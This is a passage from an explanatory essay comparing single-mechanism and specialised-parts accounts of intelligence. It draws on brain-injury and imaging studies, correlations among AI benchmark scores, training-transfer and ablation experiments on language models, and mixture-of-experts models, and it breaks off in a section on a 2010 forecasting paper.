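Imaging offers some support for treating analogy as one faculty. In 2016 Lucie Hobeika and colleagues combined the results of 27 experiments on analogies. An area near the front of the left frontal lobe was active whether people compared relations between words or between shapes. Other frontal areas responded more to one kind of material than to the other. So analogy may have a shared core that works with more specialised parts.

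Evidence from brain injuries points to the right side of the brain instead. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* reports that right frontal areas were critical for both analogy and deduction, and that these areas were very similar to those critical for Raven's puzzles. Patients with damage further back had no impairment. Activity on the left may accompany analogy without being essential to it, or the two sets of tests may have measured different things. If the injury result holds up, analogy and deduction rely on at least some of the same machinery as solving unfamiliar visual puzzles.

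Scans show that people use parietal areas when they rotate objects in their minds, and Sozer and colleagues linked spatial ability, apart from *g*, to damage on the right side of the brain. An architect needs spatial ability to imagine how shapes fit together, but must also organise a long project.

In 2000 Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman described an experienced architect with damage to his right frontal lobe. They asked him and another architect to redesign a laboratory. The patient still had a sophisticated knowledge of architecture and used it well to set out the problem. But he didn't start designing until two-thirds of the session had passed, and then he produced three unconnected fragments that he never developed. The other architect had no such difficulty.

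The patient seems to have kept his knowledge of the domain but lost the ability to turn a loosely defined problem into a plan. We would not expect this if each domain had its own module. The same loss would presumably make it harder to plan a large program or a series of experiments. However, Goel and Grafman could not establish from one design task how widely the loss applied, and other patients with similar damage might behave differently.

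### Neuronal recycling

Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen proposed in 2007 that people learn cultural skills by taking over parts of the brain that already do something similar. They called this neuronal recycling. On their account, a region's older role determines what it can learn and leaves traces in the new skill.

Their main example is reading. Readers of English, Chinese and other scripts all use nearly the same small area on the underside of the left hemisphere, which researchers call the visual word form area. Damage to this area or its connections can remove the ability to read and little else. In 1892 the neurologist Jules Dejerine described a man who could no longer read words after a stroke, although he could still see, speak, write, read digits and do sums.

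The area must become specialised for reading as people learn, much as units in a language model can become specialised through training, because writing is too recent for evolution to have built a module for reading. Without knowing the history of writing, we might have concluded from this patient that such a module had evolved.

In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues compared adults who had learned to read in childhood, in adulthood or not at all. The better people could read, the more strongly the area responded to written words. Its response to faces was slightly weaker in readers, which suggests that words had taken over some of its capacity.

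An older role in recognising objects could also explain why many children confuse *b* with *d* when they are learning to read. It is useful for the visual system to treat mirror images as equivalent, because a tiger is the same animal whether it faces left or right, but readers have to tell mirror-image letters apart.

The area's skill with visible shapes can't be the whole explanation, because Lior Reich and colleagues found in 2011 that the area also responds to Braille in people blind from birth. Its connections with other regions may matter more. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues reported that the connections children had at age five, before they could read, predicted where the area would be at age eight.

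Programming seems to recycle a much broader brain system than reading does. Liu and colleagues argue that code takes over part of a general system for reasoning and control, rather than the specialised language system. This may be because a program can be about anything, while reading always begins with the same few kinds of mark.

The evidence from brains best fits the shared-faculties answer, but those faculties work with many specialized parts of the brain. Frontal regions contribute to programming, mathematics, analogy and planning a building, while other parts deal with quantities, written words or spatial relations. A defender of the single-mechanism answer could reply that the multiple-demand network is the general procedure and that the specialized parts only supply it with information. To test this, researchers would need to give the same large group of patients unfamiliar problems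 in words, shapes and numbers. If damage to different parts of the network impaired different kinds of reasoning, the network would be hard to describe as one procedure.

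## Correlations among AI benchmark scores

Researchers apply Spearman's method to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored, as an exam. If the models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, factor analysis will find a general factor. Nearly all the models in these studies are large language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text.

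### A general factor among 591 models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed test scores from March 2024, taken from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They reduced the sample from 3,862 models to 591 because many were slight variations on one another. The 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense, and subjects such as law and health. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. The researchers had also expected four narrower factors but found only one, which combined reading with knowledge of particular subjects.

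The average among human tests is only about 0.45 to 0.50, but this comparison exaggerates the difference between people and models. All 12 of the models' tests used words or numbers, and none tested spatial ability. Human scores on the verbal parts of a standard IQ test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. People also have good and bad days, which weakens the correlations between their scores. Dividing an average correlation by the tests' average reliability, a measure of how consistent the scores are, gives a rough estimate of what the correlation would be without this noise. The models' tests had a typical reliability of 0.97, so their average correlation rises only to 0.75. Ilić and Gignac think human tests have a reliability of 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, and at 0.78 the human verbal average would rise to about 0.74. So people and models might have almost equally strong general factors on similar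 tests.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac had argued in an earlier paper that an intelligence test must set tasks that are new to the test-taker. If a model was trained on most of the internet, its training data may include many questions similar to those on the test, in which case a high score is closer to a measure of achievement.

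### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes as developers change how they build models. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025. Nineteen of the models had scores on all of five well-known benchmarks, and the first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in those scores. He then grouped the models into four periods and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

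| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of variation in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that all abilities rose together in the second period because every company was improving its models in the same way, by making them larger and using more data. Companies then began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models gained more in difficult mathematics than in general knowledge.

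Four models are too few to support the last fall in the first component's share. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still account for about 60 per cent of the variation on average, because so few scores often correlate by chance. Krakauer accepts that he cannot confirm a second factor in this period. The earlier fall is better supported. With a fifth benchmark added, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), the share fell from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third, with seven models in each.

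Even that fall might not mean that models had specialised, because the best models were by then approaching full marks on some of the benchmarks, which left little difference between them to measure. Suppose two benchmarks test the same ability, and luck moves each score by about 2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the benchmarks will correlate at 100/104, or 0.96. If the models then bunch near the top and that standard deviation shrinks to 2 points, the correlation drops to 4/8, or 0.5.

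The data also have many gaps, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks when new ones appear. Krakauer had 246 of the 546 possible scores (45 per cent, although the paper gives 42). He found almost no correlation, 0.04, between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and suggests that programming and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. But only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks in that comparison, so the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

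Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but the average would be about −0.25 even without such trade-offs. The component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so once it is removed, each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above expectation on one benchmark must be below it elsewhere. The differences between pairs could still be informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which both need long chains of reasoning, remained positively correlated (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53).

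### Two unrelated skills that improve together

Models released in 2025 are better than those released in 2022 at nearly everything, and this alone could create a general factor. In the made-up table below, developers release four models a year. Each model's chess score is listed first, followed by its French score.

| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30, 30 | 30, 10 | 10, 30 | 10, 10 |
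| 2023 | 50, 50 | 50, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |
| 2024 | 70, 70 | 70, 50 | 50, 70 | 50, 50 |
| 2025 | 90, 90 | 90, 70 | 70, 90 | 70, 70 |

In any one year, a model that is good at chess is no more likely than the others to be good at French. Perhaps separate teams work on chess and French and share no ideas. Yet across all 16 models the two scores correlate at 0.83, and the first principal component explains 92 per cent of the variation. For comparison, the correlations among eight of Krakauer's real benchmarks averaged 0.82.

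If we subtract each year's average from the scores in the table, the correlation falls to zero. But when Krakauer removed the trend over time from real scores on the five benchmarks, the correlations still averaged 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, down from 90. Progress over time explains some of the general factor, but apparently not most of it.

Model size could explain more of the correlation among scores. A company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will usually be better at most things. Developers measure size by the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and scores on that factor rose most steeply up to about 10 billion parameters.

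Training data matters too, because models differ in the amount and quality of the text they learn from. A training set that covers twice as much of the web will probably contain more chemistry, law and computer code. The usual explanation, that all the models learn from the same internet, is incomplete, because it would not account for any differences between models that had learned equally well from exactly the same text.

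Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at. A company that prepares a model for ten famous benchmarks will raise all ten scores, even if each benchmark needs separate work. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models prepare for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers.

### Controlling for size and date

Researchers have begun to measure how much of the general factor remains after they account for some of these influences.

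Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied language models' scores on 19 sets of puzzles from a public leaderboard. Scores on two sets that involve looking up facts in a list, one about penguins and one about coloured objects, had a correlation of 0.93. Scores on a test of sporting knowledge and a logic puzzle about liars had a correlation of 0.11. The average correlation between sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the models' number of parameters.

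In the same data, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the puzzles shared. Kearns regards that factor largely as a stand-in for size, and built a statistical model of the scores that includes size directly. In that model, two factors replaced the dominant one and accounted for 41 and 36 per cent. But Kearns also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at full marks. When the scores were rescaled but size was left out, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 per cent. The split therefore seems to have come from the rescaling, with little contribution from size.

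*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, August 2026) used release dates instead of model size because most companies no longer publish the size of their best models. It drew on a leaderboard that tests every model in the same way, where 96 entries had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. Zhu thought these four might form a separate factor.

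| Study | Influence removed | What the study measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| Kearns | Number of parameters | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Zhu's drop of about 15 points is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. Some of the 96 entries were the same model set to think for different lengths of time. When Zhu kept only one entry for each of 89 models, the drop was 24 points. Under the standard test, which compares the results with random data, one factor was enough both before and after the adjustment, and the economic benchmarks did not form a second factor.

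In a second test, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Their simple average accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, and using three factors raised this to 81 per cent. The improvement was small but reliable with the statistical methods that predicted best. With another kind of method, three factors predicted worse than the simple average. Three factors predicted better than the average on most of the non-economic benchmarks too, so the extra information was not specific to paid work.

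The number of factors researchers find depends partly on their rule for counting them. Zhu mentions that Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models, and that Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight among 60.

These adjustments also do not settle how much of the correlation is genuine. They may remove too little, because models of the same age and size can still differ in the quality of their data or in how much their developers spent on them. Models from one company also tend to share methods and data, and Zhu's main analysis did not adjust for this. But if developers have been steadily improving a single general mechanism, adjusting for release date will remove much of what researchers are looking for.

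### Epoch's index and "Claudiness"

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that one number can summarise a model. It covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, though most models have taken only some of the tests. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. A simple version of the calculation is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

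where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 130 would be expected to score 27 per cent, one at 140 would score 50 per cent, and one at 150 would score 73 per cent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests.

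This fits the scores well, whereas it would work badly if benchmarks had little in common. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a typical correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Like Zhu, Epoch AI warns that some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and those two would rank in the same order on almost any test.

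Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the differences between models that a single number misses. The first component accounted for about half the variation in scores, much less than in Krakauer's five benchmarks, probably partly because the tests were more varied. The second component was only just larger than chance would produce. Models with high scores on it were good at working through long tasks on a computer, but relatively poor at understanding images and at very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all made by OpenAI.

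Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce these results. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but customers want all of them and developers can afford to provide them. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on multi-step programming tasks and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

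A single score works less well when people take the same tests as AI models, because no single scale can put people above a model on one test and below it on another. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do no better than chance on graduate-level science, while many models show the opposite pattern. On the science test GPQA Diamond, educated people without specialist training scored 22 per cent, slightly below chance, and the best model scored about 95 per cent.

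The analysis therefore gave every person and model four scores, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. Four scores predicted missing results much better than one did, though some of the improvement may come from including people, and only 6 per cent of the possible results were available. Repeated runs agreed on the same four scores only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as non-experts at every skill. Even so, the comparison suggests that the differences between strong and weak models are not the same as those between models and people.

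### What the factor can say about a single model

A strong general factor among AI models is little evidence of how any one of them works. A model could consist of thousands of separate parts that all benefit from more computing power and more text. Differences between developers' budgets would then produce a general factor, even if the parts did not overlap as the elements in Thomson's model do.

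A weak general factor would be just as hard to interpret, because the factor reflects only differences between test-takers. If every developer adopted the same excellent general procedure and then gave its own model extra training in a subject of its choice, the general factor could disappear even as the models became more general. If Krakauer is right that the factor has weakened, this is one possible reason.

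The correlations still let a buyer who knows a model's scores on eleven benchmarks make a good guess about its score on a twelfth, at least if the twelfth resembles the others. They also count against the view that an AI's success in one field is unrelated to its success in another, although the connection may come from a company's spending rather than from the model itself.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that no developer has prepared for, and checking whether the scores still correlate with general capability. In the deep world they should, while in the contingent world there would be no particular reason for a model to be good at a task that developers hadn't worked on. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

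## Training experiments on AI systems and the parts found inside them

Benchmark scores can't show why two abilities improve together, but experiments can help explain it. Researchers can make identical copies of one model, train one copy only on mathematics, and compare the copies on everything else. This avoids two problems with studies of people, who differ in talent and schooling and may score higher because they expect the training to help. Researchers can also switch off part of a model, see which abilities fail, and then switch it back on.

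In most training experiments, researchers control only part of what the model learns. Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so they usually start with one that has already been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text on subjects from mathematics and code to law and medicine. These experiments therefore show what extra training changes, not whether a model that had learned only mathematics could reason about law.

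### Training on mathematics alone

There are two main ways to give a model extra training. Fine-tuning on examples teaches it to reproduce worked solutions word by word. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to right answers.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models and found that many that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually did better outside mathematics than models fine-tuned on examples. To test whether the training method caused this difference, they used both methods to train copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. The fine-tuned copy learned from solutions written by a larger Qwen model.

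| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

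Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the fine-tuned one got worse at programming and ordinary conversation. This suggests that the training method matters at least as much as the subject trained on.

The table probably exaggerates how far mathematical reasoning transfers. Training in mathematics is unlikely to make a model six times better at planning. A model that has only been pretrained has learned to continue text, not to answer questions, so it may lose marks for rambling or putting its answer in the wrong place. Any training that rewards clear final answers would fix this. The planning test also dominates the researchers' summary measure, which divides a model's average relative gain on other reasoning tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. This measure was about 80 per cent for reinforcement learning, but it would be about 15 per cent without the planning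 test.

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less damage than fine-tuning because it changes the model less. On mathematics and other reasoning tests, it did change the model's internal activity less. On the remaining tests, which included conversation, the average change was almost the same (36.9 against 38.2 on the researchers' scale), yet one copy improved and the other got much worse. The size of the change therefore can't be the whole explanation.

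### A library of strategies

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 on the same mathematics data. Reinforcement learning improved both models' mathematics but moved many of their other scores in opposite directions. Fine-tuning on examples made Gemma worse on every test outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some. The examples came from another Qwen model, so they probably suited Qwen better.

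To explain these results, Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose that a model has a library of strategies it can use in many subjects, and that reinforcement learning changes how often it uses each one. Suppose a model tries strategy A on 50 per cent of its attempts at a certain kind of problem, B on 30 per cent and C on 20 per cent. Training in mathematics then rewards A and B equally but never rewards C. In the limiting case the researchers analyse, the model stops using C and keeps A and B in their old proportions, using A 62.5 per cent of the time and B 37.5 per cent. If the model always carries out its strategy correctly, its success rate on a similar problem that only B can solve rises from 30 to 37.5 per cent, although it has learned nothing new about the subject. Its success rate on a problem that only C can solve falls from 20 per cent to zero.

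The library is an assumption, but the models' answers offer some support for it. The researchers collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7 per cent of the answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been new, but others may have been rare, since a strategy that a model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

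### Which subjects gain from which

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains, then tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved after training in other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program would do improved mainly after training on those same tasks. Training in other domains raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones.

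Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern in the smaller Qwen3-4B. They trained copies of the model on 5,000 problems in mathematics, science, logic or mixed puzzles. The logic problems were about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows the gain in percentage points on each test.

| Training | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
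|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. But training in other subjects raised scores on the logic and puzzle tests only a little. If the training had strengthened a general ability to reason, those scores should also have risen a lot.

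Both teams think pretraining explains this. The models had already seen a lot of mathematics, so almost any practice at reasoning brought out what they knew, but they had seen far fewer logic puzzles and had to learn to solve them. In support, Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite other researchers who improved Qwen models' mathematics with rewards that were random or even wrong. These rewards worked much less well on other families of models. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so a gain in mathematics after training on logic is weak evidence that the two subjects share a way of reasoning. The training may have acted more like the hint in the experiment about the general and the doctor, which helped students use a story they already remembered.

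The science results in the table need similar caution. The untrained copies scored between 8 and 11 per cent on a test where guessing would give 25 per cent, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics raised the score to only 19.6 per cent, still worse than guessing.

Cases where training on one subject harms performance on another are more informative. After training on science, a copy of the model scored 38.3 per cent on the science test. Further training on mathematics reduced this to 25.4 per cent, about the level of guessing. When mathematics came first, the final science score was 40.8 per cent. Training on mathematics could not damage an isolated module for science, so the two subjects must share something, even if it is only a habit of answering in a certain way. Mixing subjects during training can avoid much of this damage. In Yang and colleagues'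 experiments, a copy trained on mathematics, science and logic together did better on science and logic than copies trained on one of them alone.

Narrower skills can also transfer. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) trained models to use a teacher's comments to improve their answers to mathematics problems, and the models also became better at using comments on their programs. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models that practised picking the best of several mathematics answers also became better at picking the best program, but practice with programs did little for mathematics. This may be because a program with a mistake can still pass the tests, so the model sometimes received a reward for a wrong choice. Using criticism and comparing answers are subtasks in many domains, so these results fit the toolbox answer.

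The subject of a model's training problems doesn't always predict what the model learns. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model supplies the training signal. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that students trained only on programming or science problems generally improved at mathematics too, and that the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject. The students apparently learned the teacher's style of reasoning whatever the topic.

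### What training on code changes

Many AI researchers suspect that learning to program makes language models better at reasoning in general, because programs are precise and build complicated operations out of simple ones. Early evidence came from models that were trained on a lot of code and also reasoned well, but those models often differed from others in more than the amount of code.

Even a controlled experiment cannot add code to a model's training data without either removing some ordinary text or giving the model more training. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues compared models of up to 2.8 billion parameters that had or had not been trained on code during pretraining. Code raised scores for reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent in relative terms, and scores for general knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes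 another careful experiment, in which code helped with mathematics and with translating sentences into a formal notation.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models trained on data containing 25, 35 and 45 per cent code. Models trained on more code tended to score better on some science and social questions but worse on questions about the physical world, perhaps because programs rarely describe objects and materials. In models with about a billion parameters, more code also went with lower scores on two tests of whether one statement follows from another (correlations of −0.53 and −0.68), but with slightly higher scores on a third (0.25). According to the paper, such results may not hold for larger models.

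These gains and losses are easier to explain if models learn particular skills from code, such as tracking values or following nested instructions, than if code improves a single reasoning mechanism. Testing this properly would require teaching two models the same procedures, one in code and the other in plain English.

### Switching off parts of a language model

A language model consists of layers of simple units whose activity depends on the text. Researchers can look for specialised units by comparing activity during two tasks, much as neuroscientists look for specialised brain regions. They can then disable those units, a step called ablation, and check which abilities get worse.

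In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked out the units that responded most strongly to the sentences. They then disabled the top 1 per cent of these units in ten models. Given "The quick brown fox", an intact model continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". It did the same when an equal number of randomly chosen units were disabled. With its language units disabled, one model produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

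Disabling even 0.125 per cent of the units, about 160 in a model with 131,072, lowered scores on language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

The researchers had less success with other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, they compared hard and easy arithmetic, a contrast that activates the multiple-demand network in people. To find units for social reasoning, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. Disabling the reasoning units had the expected effect in only three of ten models, and disabling the social units in only four.

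A larger test was more discouraging. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, looked for the same two kinds of unit in 16 models, five of which could also process images. Disabling the most responsive units did not lower scores significantly more than disabling random ones. In one mathematics test, disabling the least responsive units lowered scores the most. Disabling the supposed mathematics units also lowered scores on all three social tests more than disabling the supposed social units did.

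*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) examined a model designed to resemble the layout of the brain and found units that responded preferentially to language, difficult mathematics or other people's thoughts. The preference was strong for language (1.39 on a standard scale), moderate for mathematics (0.54) and weak for other people's thoughts (0.15). As with brain scans, these responses don't show how much the model's performance depended on the units.

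### Looking for causes instead of activity

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a method that estimates how much each unit affects the answer. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A unit's importance is

(activity on one version − activity on the other) × (effect of that activity on the answer)

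A unit scores highly only if its activity changes between the versions and the change matters. The researchers scored units on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and selected the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent for each task. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. On average, the selected units overlapped by 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for two tasks in different domains.

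They then disabled the units for one task and tested the model on the others.

| Units disabled | Average drop on other tasks in the same domain (percentage points) | Average drop on tasks in other domains (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is the best evidence so far that language models develop specialised parts for different kinds of reasoning. Arithmetic and code shared many units, so the models did not have an entirely separate module for programming. GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, had separate units for language but no clear division between the three kinds of reasoning. Its tasks also contained words about people or materials, so vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the division in the newer models.

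The domains still shared some units. An overlap of 3.0 per cent between domains is at least 30 times what chance would produce, because two random selections of 0.1 per cent would overlap by no more than 0.1 per cent. Some of these shared units may do something broadly useful, and others may only help with the format of the answer.

The method could also miss a shared faculty. If a unit helps the model retain both numbers, and does so in the same way for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, its activity doesn't differ between the two problems and its score is zero. Han and colleagues also examined only one kind of unit, leaving out the attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the text and would be a natural place to look for something like working memory.

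This may help explain why the two studies of language units found different effects on other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a model without its language units could not do any task in words, unlike the three men with severe aphasia, who could still do sums. In Han and colleagues' experiment, disabling language units left reasoning almost untouched. AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled ten times as large a share of the units, and chose those that distinguish sentences from nonsense, which a model needs to read the question. Han and colleagues chose units that decide details of grammar, such as whether a noun should be singular, and losing these only makes a model's grammar worse.

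Other abilities may be less separate than the four domains suggest. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence, from disabling units in 13 models, that social reasoning shares mechanisms with working out what speakers mean but don't say. The strength of the evidence depended heavily on which examples the researchers used to find the units.

Ablation can also mislead researchers about what a part does. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most attention heads can be removed with little loss, yet removing a handful of critical neurons can make a model produce repetitive noise. A part may look useless because it has a backup, or look responsible for every ability when it only keeps the system stable.

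### Experts and routers

Some models have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each word or word fragment to a few of them. OLMoE, an openly available model, has 64 experts in each layer and uses 8 at a time. The main purpose is to save computing power by leaving most of the model idle at any moment.

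Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry, though their name suggests it. The router and the experts learn together with the rest of the model, through next-word prediction. Designers usually also try to keep the router from overusing any expert, which makes it harder for one expert to handle all the text on a common subject.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes researchers as divided over whether experts specialise in broad subjects such as biology or coding, or mostly respond to surface features such as grammar. It concludes that experts do narrow jobs, often within one subject. Early layers tend to handle the forms of words and middle layers grammar. Deeper layers tend to supply knowledge of a subject, and the last ones handle formatting. Some experts, mostly in the middle and later layers, come close to covering a whole subject.

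Texts on different subjects use different words, so a division by vocabulary can look like a division by subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tried to separate the two in OLMoE. The units most used for different subjects overlapped by about 24 per cent. Counting only word fragments that occurred in all 18 groups of texts raised the overlap to 48 per cent. Vocabulary therefore explains part of the division, but the model still used partly different units for the same fragment when the subject changed. Only 6 to 11 kinds of fragment occurred in every group, so the comparison covers very little of the language.

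The same study found that a single expert often contains units for several subjects, so the model's knowledge does not divide along the boundaries that engineers built into it.

### A general learner with specialised parts

The six models in Han and colleagues' study developed specialised parts even though they had no built-in experts. A single training procedure adjusted all their connections to improve predictions, whether the text was about grammar, algebra or jealousy.

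Networks that process images can do the same. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to recognise both faces and objects, and it developed largely separate parts for the two tasks. One likely reason is that if the same units handled both, an adjustment that improved face recognition could make object recognition worse. Such interference can be severe, as it was when the science scores collapsed after training in mathematics.

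A general learning procedure can produce a system with both shared and specialised parts, as the overlap between arithmetic and code suggests. The single-mechanism answer can therefore be right about how a system learns without being right about how it works after training.

### From trained networks to brains

Han and colleagues argue that their results help explain why human brains have specialised networks. One theory is that brains specialise because using few neurons for each task saves energy. But language models also specialise, even though nothing in their training penalises them for using many units. Specialisation therefore doesn't require a need to save energy, though that need may still have contributed to it in brains.

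They also compare brains and language models to bats and birds, which evolved wings independently. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because language models learn from text that people wrote. If human brains process physics and gossip separately, human writing may also separate them, and a model could learn the division from it. The researchers also chose their four domains because brains have a network for each, which would have made it hard to find a division that exists only in machines.

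Brains and models also learn differently. A large model is trained on far more words than a person could read in a lifetime, and it starts with random connections, while a baby's brain already has a rough layout. Children have less experience to learn from than models do, so they may need more help from inherited structure. The face units in Dobs's network came from learning alone, so a brain region that responds to faces could in principle arise the same way. But the network doesn't show whether a child's brain develops one that way. To find out, researchers would have to study very young infants, or animals raised without seeing faces.

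## What each answer predicted about AI progress and what has happened

Forecasts are a harder test of a theory of intelligence than experiments on trained models, because almost any theory can explain a result once it is known. Several people used their views of intelligence to predict, years before large language models could do much, how AI would develop. We can now compare many of those predictions with events.

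### A forecasting paper from 2010

In 2010, Salamon and colleagues described a dispute between two views of intelligence, which they argued imply different futures. On the first view, efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as they do in physics. They illustrated it with a remark by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". McCarthy expected the theoretical breakthrough to come before the big engineering project. On the second view, which Salamon and colleagues traced to Cosmides and Tooby, intelligence is a Swiss army knife of solutions to special cases.

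| | If intelligence follows from simple principles | If it is a collection of special cases |
|---|---|---|
| How human-level AI arrives | Through a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning | Gradually |
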